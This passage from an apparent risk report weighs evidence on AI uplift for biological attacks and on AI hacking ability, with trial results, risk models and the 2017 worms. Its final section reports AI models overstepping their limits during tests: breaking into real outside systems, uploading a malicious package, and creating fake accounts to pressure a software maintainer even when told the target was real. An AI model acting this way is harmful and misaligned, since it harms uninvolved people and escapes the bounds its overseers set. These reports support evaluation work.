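Some researchers think the debate focuses too much on novices. They expect AI to make trained biologists dangerous sooner, because they already know how to do most of the work and may need help with only a few steps. Trained users can also ask precise questions and recognise bad advice. Hong and colleagues suggest this may be why AI has sped up trained researchers' work in other studies but did little for the beginners in their own trial.

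AI could benefit novices and trained people differently. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a project has five steps, and that a novice has a 30% chance of completing each one and a trained biologist has an 80% chance. The novice's chance of completing all five is about 0.2%, and the biologist's is 33%. If AI prevents a third of the failures at every step, the novice's chance rises to about 4% and the biologist's to 49%. The novice's chance is then about 18 times as high but still small, while the biologist's has risen by 16 percentage points.

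Trained people could therefore reach a worrying level of ability first. They would not necessarily be the largest source of risk later, because in Righetti's model science and engineering graduates outnumber biology PhDs by more than a hundred to one.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of research published up to September, says that experts in neighbouring fields may also use AI to bridge gaps between disciplines, and that how much AI helps may depend on how much the user already knows. The review describes the evidence from laboratory tasks as mixed. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that AI agents could "raise the ceiling" for the most skilled users by letting them test and improve many more designs than before.

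However, experts may have less to learn from a model because they already know much of what it could tell them. Several specialists who tested Claude Mythos Preview said it helped most with the subjects they knew least about, though one cautioned that people may simply be worse at noticing a model's mistakes outside their own field.

OpenAI's 2024 study slightly supports the idea that trained people benefit more from AI. On a ten-point scale, AI raised the accuracy of PhD biologists' plans by 0.88 points and of students' plans by 0.25 points. Neither gain was statistically significant.

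### Trials with trained biologists

Most of the recent evidence on trained people comes from Anthropic. Few other companies had tested people at all by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, compared seven developers in July 2025 and credited only Anthropic with a trial of this kind (*Indicator Human uplift trials*, 2025).

In two of its trials, Anthropic asked biologists with PhDs but no background in weapons or defence work to write a complete plan for building a virus from synthetic DNA. In the first trial, in 2025, those who used Claude Opus 4.5 did 1.97 times as well as those who had only the internet. In the second, which Anthropic reported in April 2026, plans written with Claude Mythos Preview averaged 0.64 out of 1, about 1.7 times the 0.37 average for plans written with only the internet. Anthropic describes the plans written with Mythos Preview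 as significantly better.

The graders also checked for 18 kinds of error, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. Plans written with Mythos Preview contained an average of 4.3 such errors. The best plan had two, and all but two of the participants' plans had at least four. Anthropic had decided beforehand that an average below 1.8 would be a notable result, and the biologists' average was well above that. Even with a perfect plan, they would still have had to do laboratory work that is difficult for specialists.

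These trials were small. Twelve biologists used Mythos Preview and six had only the internet. Another ten used Claude Opus 4.6 and made an average of 6.6 critical errors, compared with 5.6 for the group that used the older Opus 4.5. But the Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of three, and in groups this small a few strong or weak participants can change the average, so the trials are better evidence that AI helps than of how much each new model adds.

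Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five plans alone, with software tools. These plans averaged 4.0 critical errors, about the same as the biologists' plans. This is some evidence against the idea that trained people get more out of AI, because the biologists' training does not seem to have improved on what the model could do alone. A general biology PhD may not be enough, and correcting the model may take someone who has worked on the same kind of virus.

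In June 2026, Anthropic published a test of whether AI could make up for a lack of specialist knowledge. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the pairs included a specialist in plant diseases. Two of the three pairs without a specialist did better than all the specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that work like this would take an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

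The advantage disappeared when Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1. The specialists did slightly better this time, although the graders could not reliably tell their work from that of the others. The results show that AI can narrow the gap between specialists and other biologists, but they do not measure how much AI helped either group, because every pair in both exercises used it. Nobody tested whether the plans would work.

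Expertise also mattered when people used Mythos 5.1. The model gave optimistic plans and dismissed practical obstacles until someone challenged it, and then it readily changed its advice. People who knew how to challenge it caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans. In a separate June trial, five teams tried to plan a catastrophic attack. Each team included a biologist with a PhD, an experienced AI user and someone with operational expertise. The teams reported moderate to high uplift for most stages, but every plan had critical gaps.

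### What the trials mean for the dates

As of mid-2026, nobody had published a trial of whether AI helps experienced biologists in the laboratory. OpenAI reports testing whether AI can improve a standard method for joining pieces of DNA, but that experiment measured the quality of the model's ideas, not how much it adds to a person's skill. Righetti explains that trials with experts are harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define when the research is new, and work that could be misused needs closer supervision. He wants researchers to start testing designs for these trials now.

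The evidence therefore supports an earlier date for trained people than for novices, but only for planning. By the end of 2025, AI was roughly doubling the quality of biologists' written plans. If it helps them as much in the laboratory, it already gives trained people serious uplift. But a better plan may change their chances of success very little if most of their failures come from the physical work. Anyone who dates the danger from trials of written plans is assuming that the first possibility is closer to the truth.

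The Active Site trial found that AI gave novices at most a modest benefit in the laboratory in summer 2025. A forecaster who dated serious laboratory help for novices to spring 2025 because of o3's test score should therefore move that date later. The trial is much weaker evidence that such help is still years away, because the published laboratory trials all used models from 2025 or earlier. Developers released four new leading models while the Active Site trial was running, and its results came out six months after it ended.

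Righetti proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests are still a good guide. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as developing a leading biology test, but it took a team of four more than a year. He expects later trials to be faster, and he thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money.

If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a new trial would need about 300 people in each group, four times as many as Active Site had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Righetti gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would matter for policy. About 80 people in each group would be enough to detect that, so repeating Active Site's trial at its original size with the models of late 2026 could show whether novices now get that much help.

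## How much laboratory skill and access limit biological attacks

A user can get instructions for an experiment from a model, but still has to do the work, with suitable equipment and without attracting attention. Experts disagree about how many people could manage this. That number affects how dangerous better models would be, because AI can supply advice more easily than it can supply practice or a private laboratory.

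### Kinds of tacit knowledge

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi. In *The Making of a Biosafety Officer*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a laboratory safety specialist describes picking up such knowledge "here and there" over nearly three decades.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an October 2026 essay by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak for SecureBio, distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge. Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgement that people could write down but usually haven't, such as what a particular failure probably means. Somatic tacit knowledge is muscle memory and other physical skill. Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a group that has worked out its methods together.

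AI is best placed to supply the weak kind of tacit knowledge. OpenAI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote an unpublished set of multiple-choice questions with answers that should be obscure to anyone who has not tried the procedure or does not know people in the field. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that every model tested beat 63%, the score of a PhD expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the 80% that experts reached by consensus. A multiple-choice test can only cover knowledge that someone has put into words, so we can learn little from these scores about the other two kinds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says only that AI can provide "some kinds" of tacit knowledge.

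Physical skill may need a different kind of teaching. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices might get more from AI through augmented reality, which could show them what to do as they work. Righetti imagines a future model that watches through a camera and corrects the user's technique. Such coaching could reduce the practice a beginner needs, but wouldn't eliminate it.

### What happened in state weapons programmes

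Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that a lack of tacit knowledge has held back biological weapons more than a lack of technology. Her main example is a weapon that one Soviet institute designed and a plant in Kazakhstan had to produce. The plant received samples and extensive written instructions, but production took five years. Its staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work beside them. They then needed three more years to adapt the process to their own equipment and conditions, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

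In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she describes another Soviet facility, which recruited leading civilian virologists. They spent about five years learning weapons work, even though experienced weapons scientists were training them. The American programme started without such teachers, and its scientists told her it took them about two decades to feel they knew enough. In her view, only these two countries ever succeeded in developing biological weapons, and their success was limited. She also found that experience with one organism helped little with another, so a group that failed with one and switched had to start learning again.

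Former weapons scientists did not always recognise how much they knew. When Ouagrham-Gormley asked one from the Soviet programme whether terrorists could make a biological weapon, he said it would be easy. She then asked him to go through the process, and at each stage he thought of more knowledge, equipment or colleagues that the terrorists would need. By the end, he conceded that it was not so simple. Former American weapons scientists reacted in the same way.

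Ouagrham-Gormley therefore doubts that a chatbot could replace this experience. Even perfect instructions do not give the user manual skill or the ability to adapt a procedure to a different laboratory. She also thinks no single person can hold all the knowledge a weapons programme needs, because some of it exists only in teams and disappears when they break up.

This history is an uncertain guide to what a lone attacker could do. The Soviet and American programmes aimed to produce weapons on a large scale, which involved stages that someone hoping to start an epidemic might not need. Some of the experts and sources Righetti consulted also point out that many accounts of tacit knowledge rely on cases from the 1980s and 1990s, and that methods have since become simpler and training materials more common. Revill and Jefferson argued in 2014 that information technology was already weakening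 parts of the barrier. But the state programmes had money, staff and legal protection that a lone attacker would lack.

### SecureBio's reply

Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement takes years to acquire, but they argue that some laboratory skills are easier to learn than others. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to follow a whole procedure correctly and recognise common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to new conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years.

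They argue that the simplest route to causing harm requires only basic skills. Many procedures tolerate mistakes, and many people already have the necessary competence. American universities and colleges awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students, including high-schoolers, enter an international biological engineering competition each year. A few teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home.

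These examples show that basic skills are widespread, but most students have teachers, working equipment and colleagues to ask. The practitioners Olvera interviewed compare biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and failing repeatedly under supervision. They think a person alone in an improvised laboratory might take weeks to understand why the work kept failing. A reader with laboratory experience replied that this account was slightly exaggerated, and that ordinary coordination and first-year university knowledge were enough for most of the tasks it described.

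The trial by Hong and colleagues partly supports both sides. Many of the novices learned to grow cells, which fits SecureBio's estimate for basic skills, but very few completed all the core tasks. People can evidently learn individual techniques quickly and still fail at a longer project.

The main disagreement is over whether an attacker could avoid the steps that need expert judgement. This is hard to settle in public because a convincing demonstration of an easy route would also help attackers find it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes an analysis that found leading models could accurately guide a user through making a live virus from synthetic DNA, and concluded that other researchers had overstated the tacit-knowledge barrier. Ouagrham-Gormley would object that accurate guidance is still only written information.

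The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) takes a position between the two. It draws on a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts and warns policymakers not to assume either that a model's impressive answers will turn into real ability or that today's bottlenecks will last.

### Two counts of capable Americans

Matt Sharkey of RAND and Michael Montague of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute each gave Olvera an estimate of how many people in the United States have the skill and access to misuse viral genomes. Both started with a large group of trained people and removed those who lacked something an attacker would need.

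| Step | Sharkey | Montague |
|---|---|---|
| Starting group | 100,000 academics and doctoral students | 400,000 to 700,000 people, including industry staff |
| Can do basic genetic work | 75% | No separate reduction |
| Have suitable equipment | 20% to 30% | 10% |
| Know how to turn a genome into a working virus | About a third | 10% |
| Can work unsupervised for long enough | No reduction | 1% |
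| Result | 6,000 to 10,000 | 40 to 70 |

Sharkey's published result seems to leave out his own 75% step. Applying it would lower the result to between 5,000 and 7,500. He also thought that including the private sector could multiply his total by 1.5 to 3, to between 9,000 and 30,000. These are rough calculations, but an error of that size is small compared with the roughly 150-fold gap between the two results.

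Olvera reports that Montague and Sharkey disagreed mainly about how difficult it is to produce a working virus from a genome, and whether anyone would notice a person using a laboratory at night. The second disagreement has by far the larger effect. Montague assumes the project would take several hundred days, and that only one person in a hundred could use a laboratory unsupervised for that long. Without the requirement for unsupervised access, his total would rise to between 4,000 and 7,000, close to Sharkey's. If he also accepted Sharkey's view that a third of people could produce a working virus from a genome, his total would be between 13,000 and 23,000, well inside Sharkey's range for academia and industry together.

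If an AI model could teach everyone with suitable equipment how to do the difficult step, Sharkey's total would triple, to between 20,000 and 30,000. Montague's would rise tenfold, but only to between 400 and 700, because a chatbot cannot stop colleagues from noticing what someone is doing. AI could weaken that obstacle indirectly if it made the project much shorter.

Montague's count also leaves out people who might set up their own laboratory. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed thought that practical obstacles such as obtaining equipment and avoiding the police were considerably easier than the laboratory work. If they are right, supervision at universities and companies gives less protection than Montague's 1% suggests. Even so, Righetti's figures for trained biologists are close to Sharkey's. Scaling them to the United States by the ratio he uses gives roughly 8,600 biology PhDs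 who could make a virus.

### From capable people to an epidemic

Righetti's model estimates what such numbers mean for the risk of an attack. It covers individuals and groups of up to five people who act without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, and it defines an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. The calculation is:

expected deaths per year = number of people × share who could make a virus × share who could overcome practical obstacles × share who would try in a year × share of attacks that start an epidemic × deaths in an epidemic

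The second input depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti looked at past terrorist plots, a survey of experts and superforecasters, and data on diets and gym memberships. He concluded that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the effort required doubles. Of those who put in one month, 32% would last three months and 8% would last a year.

The median survey respondent thought that a science or engineering graduate had a 0.8% chance of making a virus after three months of effort, 3.5% after six months and 7% after a year. By these estimates, about 63% of successful graduates would come from the small minority who persisted for at least a year. A model would therefore increase the number of capable people most if it let beginners succeed within three to six months, before most of them give up.

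Righetti then supposes that AI passes two tests. In the first, a randomized trial finds that AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus within three months. In the second, graduates using AI produce attack plans that a panel appointed by US national security officials rates as satisfactory. Each arrow in the table goes from an input's value without this help to its value with it. The last row is the product of the inputs.

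| Input | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Could also overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 → 0.06 per million | 0.01 → 0.02 per million |
| Attacks that start an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
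| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.03% → 0.69% | 0.01% → 0.21% |

For example, 150,000 × 20% × 67% gives about 20,000 PhDs who are capable without AI help. If 0.3 per million of them try each year, the annual chance of an attempt is about 0.6%, and a fifth of that is 0.12%.

Adding the three groups gives an annual chance of about 0.16% without AI help and 1.1% with it. Righetti's own results, 0.15% and 1.05%, come from simulations that vary every input across its plausible range. In those simulations, AI help raises the number of capable people from 89,000 to 981,000 and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Risk grows more slowly than the number of capable people because the newly capable people are less likely than PhDs to attempt an attack.

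The extra 10 percentage points among graduates alone would raise the annual chance from about 0.16% to 0.47%. Righetti also assumes that a model this helpful would double the success rate of PhDs and raise other people's tenfold, which brings the chance to about 0.69%. The rest of the increase comes from his assumption that people without a biology PhD would be twice as likely to try once they knew AI had improved their odds. Several of his reviewers thought this last assumption too speculative and left it out of their own estimates.

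Righetti assumes that the share of people who overcome the practical obstacles stays the same with AI, because two effects roughly cancel out. AI's help with attack planning would raise the share, but the people who could make a virus only with AI's help would lower it. The few graduates who could make one without AI would be unusually able and determined, so they would also be better than average at everything else. Those who needed AI would be less capable, and more of them would fail at the practical stages.

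### How much one uncertain input can change the result

Suppose a million people are capable of an attack and one in 20 million of them tries in a given year, which is close to the average in Righetti's AI scenario. That gives an expected 0.05 attempts a year. If a fifth of attempts start an epidemic, the chance of an epidemic is about 1% a year.

If the willingness to try is ten times as high, at one in 2 million, and the other inputs stay the same, the annual chance of an epidemic is about 10%. If it is a tenth as high, at one in 200 million, the chance is 0.1%, which is lower than Righetti's estimate for a world without AI help. For graduates in that world, his 90% range for willingness to try runs from 0.003 to 0.3 per million, a hundredfold difference. Uncertainty about motives can therefore outweigh the sevenfold effect he attributes to AI.

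The gap between Sharkey's and Montague's estimates would change the expected rate of attempts by the same proportion. At Righetti's rate for biology PhDs, 8,000 capable Americans would produce about one attempt every 400 years, and 55 would produce one every 60,000 years.

A tenfold change in an input changes the total risk tenfold only if it applies to everyone. In Righetti's scenario, the success rate of graduates rises elevenfold, but this alone only triples the total risk, because PhDs account for most of the initial risk.

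Righetti asked six specialists and five superforecasters to review an earlier draft and make their own estimates.

| Who | Annual chance without AI help | With AI help | 90% range with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% | 1.05% | 0.15% to 12.75% |
| All 11 reviewers (median) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.1% to 3.3% |
| The six specialists (median) | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.08% to 4.3% |

The specialists expected AI to increase the number of capable people from 75,000 to 350,000, a much smaller rise than Righetti's. One reviewer could not see AI solving the technical problems for a lone attacker, while another thought AI might have a stronger effect than most people expected. On some inputs, reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap.

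The similar medians only modestly support Righetti's figures, because the reviewers had read his reasoning and estimates before giving their own, which may have drawn their answers towards his. The survey by Williams and colleagues is a more independent check, because its respondents had not seen his estimates. Their baseline of 0.3% a year was twice Righetti's, though he points out that they also counted laboratory accidents.

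More trials could narrow the range of estimates for laboratory success. Righetti expects willingness to attack to be much harder to estimate, because public records miss plots that police stop early or never announce. For one poison, public records show about one incident in the United States every three years, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year intend to use it. He thinks government agencies with private information may be able to estimate willingness better.

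## Whether AI hacking ability will turn into catastrophic damage

Experts largely agree that AI gives cyber attackers practical help, though they still disagree about how much it helps biological attackers. AI models can find unknown flaws in widely used software, write code that exploits them, and carry an attack through a simulated company network. Experts disagree about how much damage this will cause. Some expect attacks that cost tens of billions of dollars or shut down essential services, while others expect defenders with the same models to fix most of the flaws in time.

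### How quickly hacking ability improved

To break into a program, an attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit that uses it. Until early 2026, models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found flaws in the Firefox web browser but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times in the same experiment.

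Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and found a complete, working exploit the next morning. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for hacking, and Carlini and colleagues attribute its ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Other developers' models will therefore probably gain the same ability as they improve.

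Anthropic worried more about Mythos's ability to write exploits than its ability to find flaws, and this was a main reason it restricted access to the model, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, also found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but found it unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice. This combination is concerning because defenders need to find flaws to fix them but seldom need working exploits.

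The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizons for hacking, much as METR does for software, but requires a model to succeed in 80% of attempts rather than half. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in February 2026 that the time horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing roughly sixfold a year. Its estimate three months earlier was eight months, or a little under threefold a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend. They solved nearly all of the longest tasks, so the test can no longer measure how good they are.

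A later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks. It succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts at one and 3 of 10 at the other. But the networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them, so the results don't show how well models would do against a company watching for intruders. OpenAI has since placed GPT-6 Astra at its top level for cybersecurity, which concerns well-defended systems.

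### The worms of 2017

Halstead and Righetti try to estimate the damage such abilities could cause by studying worms (self-spreading programs) that destroy or lock data. They chose this threat because it seems to depend mainly on a single skill, unlike an attack on a power grid.

Worms used to be common. Of the 17 major worms in a dataset covering 1998 to 2023, 13 appeared by the end of 2004, and individual hackers seem to have written many of them. One of them, ILOVEYOU, infected about 50 million computers. Microsoft and other companies responded with email filters and regular security updates. In 2004, a change to the default settings of Windows XP raised the share of users with up-to-date software from 5% to 90%. The dataset contains only two worms released since 2009, WannaCry and NotPetya, both from 2017.

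WannaCry and NotPetya both used exploits that the US National Security Agency developed for spying. A group called the Shadow Brokers stole these tools and published them in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many users had not yet installed it. North Korea launched WannaCry in May, apparently to raise money, and the worm infected about 230,000 computers within hours. A security researcher then found and activated a built-in off switch. Russia launched NotPetya in June to damage Ukraine. It infected roughly 670,000 computers, including some at foreign companies with Ukrainian offices, such as the shipping firm Maersk, and even some at companies in Russia.

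### Why elite exploits are the bottleneck

Halstead and Righetti treat the leak as a natural experiment. Two highly damaging worms appeared within about ten weeks of elite exploits being published, and none appeared in the years before or after. This suggests that attackers already had the other skills they needed, but lacked the exploits or were unwilling to use up their own.

Prices and development time also suggest that few hackers can write elite exploits. NSA analysts reportedly spent nearly a year on the main exploit in both worms. Brokers pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit, whereas criminals sell the component that locks a victim's files for about $1,000. If ordinary professional hackers could write elite exploits, tens of thousands of people could supply the market and the price would collapse. Attackers used only about four known elite exploits between 2020 and 2024,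 and about five in 2025. Most came from governments or from companies that sell spyware to them.

The other steps are not trivial, however. For weeks after the leak, anyone could download the exploits, yet no individual hacker or criminal group used them to launch a worm as destructive as WannaCry. Even WannaCry, which a state created, contained many errors. But within about a month of the leak, an unknown developer released a comparably complex worm. It had no destructive component, and the developer shut it down after it attracted publicity.

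Halstead and Righetti estimate an 8% chance that a professional hacker working alone, if given an elite exploit, could complete the remaining steps within a year. The median superforecaster they surveyed said 7%, and the median expert said 0%. If AI helped only with exploits, most such hackers would still fail. But a model good enough to write an elite exploit would probably also be good at the rest of the programming.

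Several reviewers suggested that worms without elite exploits could cause comparable harm. If they are right, AI could create a serious danger before it reaches the milestone in the GovAI study.

### Who would release a worm

The study's risk model divides potential attackers into five groups. For each group, it multiplies the chance that members can launch a worm by the chance that at least one is willing to. The table gives the estimates of the two researchers, the median expert, and the median superforecaster, in that order.

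| Attacker | Approximate number | At least one would be willing in a given year | Could write an elite exploit within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hacker | 1 million | 99% / 90% / 99% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| Professional hacker working alone | 10,000 to 100,000 | 85% / 85% / 99% | 0.1% / 0% / 0.5% |
| Team of 10 experienced hackers | 100 to 1,000 | 4% / 60% / 90% | 6% / 1% / 25% |
| State with a team of 100 | 10 to 50 | 4% / 57% / 18% | 33% / 27% / 70% |
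| State with a team of 1,000 | About 5 | 3% / 35% / 5% | 95% / 94% / 95% |

There are so many individual hackers that at least one would almost certainly release a worm if they could, but they can't write the exploits. The most capable states could write them, but they have good reasons not to release a worm, which is hard to control, may hit allies or their own country, and uses up an exploit they could have used for spying. Criminals prefer to avoid attention. The gang behind Conficker, a 2008 worm, never used it for a significant attack because it had spread to about 10 million computers and the whole security industry was watching. Targeted theft also pays better. Victims of the WannaCry worm sent its creators only about $250,000, whereas North Korea took up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange in a single theft in 2025.

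If p is the chance that a given group attacks in a year, the model calculates the chance of at least one attack as

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

With the median answers, including those for the steps after the exploit, this formula gives an annual chance of roughly 4% on the researchers' estimates, 26% on the superforecasters' and 38% on the experts', compared with a historical rate of about 13%. Most of the risk comes from the leading states on the experts' figures, but from criminal teams and middle-ranking states on the superforecasters'.

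If AI let a quarter of professional hackers write elite exploits, which is the condition the study tests, between 2,500 and 25,000 people would have an ability that only a few governments and specialised companies have today. If 8% of them could also complete the other steps, between 200 and 2,000 people could each launch a worm alone.

The formula does not use these numbers. It treats everyone in a group as equally able, so either all professional hackers can build a worm or none can. Abilities actually vary, and one capable, willing person is enough to build a worm. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that a separate input for the number of attackers might have been better. Including that input could considerably raise the estimated risk from individuals.

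### What the survey respondents expected

Halstead and Righetti also asked their respondents to estimate the overall risk directly. The first wave, in July and August 2025, had 21 respondents, of whom 13 were superforecasters and 8 were experts. The second, in December 2025 and January 2026, had 17, including only 4 experts. They chose experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the study. With so few experts, one or two different answers could noticeably change their median.

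The main question was how likely it was that at least one data-damaging worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage during 2026. The median expert put the chance at 41% if a study at the end of 2025 found that AI enabled a quarter of professional hackers to write elite exploits. That was about 3.5 times the estimate without further AI progress (so about 12%). Under the same condition, the median superforecaster put the chance at 15%, three times the estimate without further progress (so about 5%).

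Both figures are conditional on AI reaching a milestone it had not reached by then, and on an open-weight release without safeguards. They measure how much respondents thought the ability would matter, not how likely they thought a disaster was in 2026.

Respondents expected such worms to cause much more total damage than they have in the past. Without further AI progress, the median expert expected $15 billion in losses in 2026 and the median superforecaster $10 billion, compared with a historical average of about $1 billion a year. With the AI ability, the medians rose to $67 billion and $33 billion. Halstead and Righetti find the $15 billion and $10 billion estimates implausible. Part of the difference from past losses may come from very unlikely disasters. Both groups gave about a 0.1% chance of losses between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which alone adds $1 billion to $10 billion to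 the expected total. Halstead and Righetti trust their risk model more, and it implies that the AI ability would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage from the first major worm.

The study's summary gives 2031 as the year the median expert expected AI to reach the milestone and 2029 for the median superforecaster, but its main text gives 2032 and 2030, citing the first wave. The one-year difference matters little because Mythos has made all four dates look conservative.

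Mythos Preview came close to part of the milestone. One of its exploits took full control of a computer remotely without any action by the user. But an elite exploit has to work on more than 10 million systems, and this one attacked an operating system that runs on only a small share of servers. Anthropic's published results also came mostly from expert teams with large computing budgets, not from moderately skilled hackers.

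### How large the damage could be

Estimates of the damage from the 2017 attacks are rough, even for NotPetya, which is better studied than WannaCry. Crosignani and colleagues added up $1.8 billion in losses at eight companies that NotPetya hit directly and $7.3 billion in lost revenue at businesses that depended on them. Their total leaves out Ukrainian companies, although Ukraine had about three-quarters of the infections. It may also count as losses some sales that went to rival firms or that customers postponed. A cruder calculation, based on a Ukrainian minister's estimate, gives only $2.6 billion. Halstead and Righetti settle on about $10 billion for NotPetya and $1 billion to $4 billion for WannaCry.

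Both attacks could have been much worse. Before the researcher activated WannaCry's off switch, the number of infected computers was doubling about every 1.2 hours. Eight more hours at that pace would have meant 24 million infections and, if costs rose in proportion, $210 billion in damage.

That figure is probably too high. A worm slows down as it runs out of vulnerable computers and as defenders disconnect machines and install fixes. Costs also rise more slowly than infections, because a company that has already shut down loses little more when the rest of its computers fail. In 2019, the insurance market Lloyd's estimated losses of $85 billion to $193 billion across three severe but plausible scenarios.

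Defences have improved since 2017. Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 users infected by WannaCry, and modern security software can detect a worm by its behaviour even if its code is new. Halstead and Righetti therefore use about $150 billion as a rough upper limit on the damage from an attack today. Only a worm near that limit would reach the $100 billion that OpenAI and several of the surveys use to define a catastrophe. The estimates cover only economic losses, so they leave out harm to patients when a worm disables a hospital.

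### Whether defenders can fix flaws fast enough

AI helps both attackers and defenders find software flaws. It also helps attackers write exploits and software companies write patches. But a patch protects only the people who install it, and AI has done less to speed up installation. Hospitals and factories, for example, may need to test a patch first or wait for a convenient time to restart their machines.

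Users install patches faster than they used to. Data from 2008 to 2014 suggest that it took about 100 days for half of users to install a patch. Halstead and Righetti think that 90% of users of popular software now do so within two weeks to three months. When attackers were exploiting flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email servers in 2021, owners patched more than 92% of them within 23 days. But if 8% of 10 million systems stayed unpatched, 800,000 would still be vulnerable, which is more than NotPetya infected.

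Attackers can move much faster. In one test, Mythos wrote demonstration exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed Windows flaws, and finished the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release.

Halstead and Righetti expect the release of a more capable model to increase the risk for between two weeks and three months. After 6 to 12 months, defenders should start to benefit as companies replace old software with versions they have checked using AI. The researchers are unsure about the longer term, which depends partly on how many flaws AI keeps finding in software already in use.

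The pattern of risk rising and then falling is clearest for a single release. New versions of Mythos have come out every few months, and if each can find flaws that the previous one missed, a new period of higher risk may begin before the last one ends.

Carlini and colleagues also expect a difficult transition followed by a lasting advantage for defenders. They compare AI with fuzzers, programs that feed software huge amounts of random input to make it crash. Fuzzers helped attackers, as security experts had feared, but are now an essential tool for defenders.

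In a survey led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, experts also expected the attackers' advantage to fade, from 31.7% within two years to 12.8% within five and 0.46% within ten (Potter, Guo and colleagues, 2025, *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*). These figures describe the relative advantage of attackers over defenders, not the chance of a disaster. Only 34 of the 129 people who opened the survey completed it, and they answered before Mythos existed. Potter and colleagues also reviewed 183 publications and found that AI was already widely used for attacks but had had no measurable effect on developing and installing fixes.

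The figures for 2026 support both sides. The French technology site Clubic reported that researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and says that attackers still exploit about 1.4% of known flaws. If that percentage has held steady while the total more than doubled, the number of exploited flaws has also more than doubled, to about 1,400.

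Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any previous full year, according to Krebs on Security. But many fixes lag far behind discovery. When Mythos Preview came out in April, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported that VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, so by that count about 4% had a fix. A flaw known only to Anthropic and the maintainer is less dangerous than a public one, but another capable model could find it independently.

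### Real attacks and accidents during tests

Attackers already use AI in real operations. In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude for large-scale data theft and extortion, and around the same time the security company ESET identified what it called the first AI-powered ransomware, Transformer reported. In February 2026, Amazon's researchers described a Russian-speaking group that had used AI to plan, manage and carry out successful attacks on more than 600 network security devices, according to Axios' *What a catastrophic AI cyberattack will look like* (2026). None of these cases came close to causing as much damage as NotPetya.

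Some of the clearest demonstrations of what models can do to real systems were accidents. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

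In a separate test by AISI in July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm. When AISI repeated the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often.

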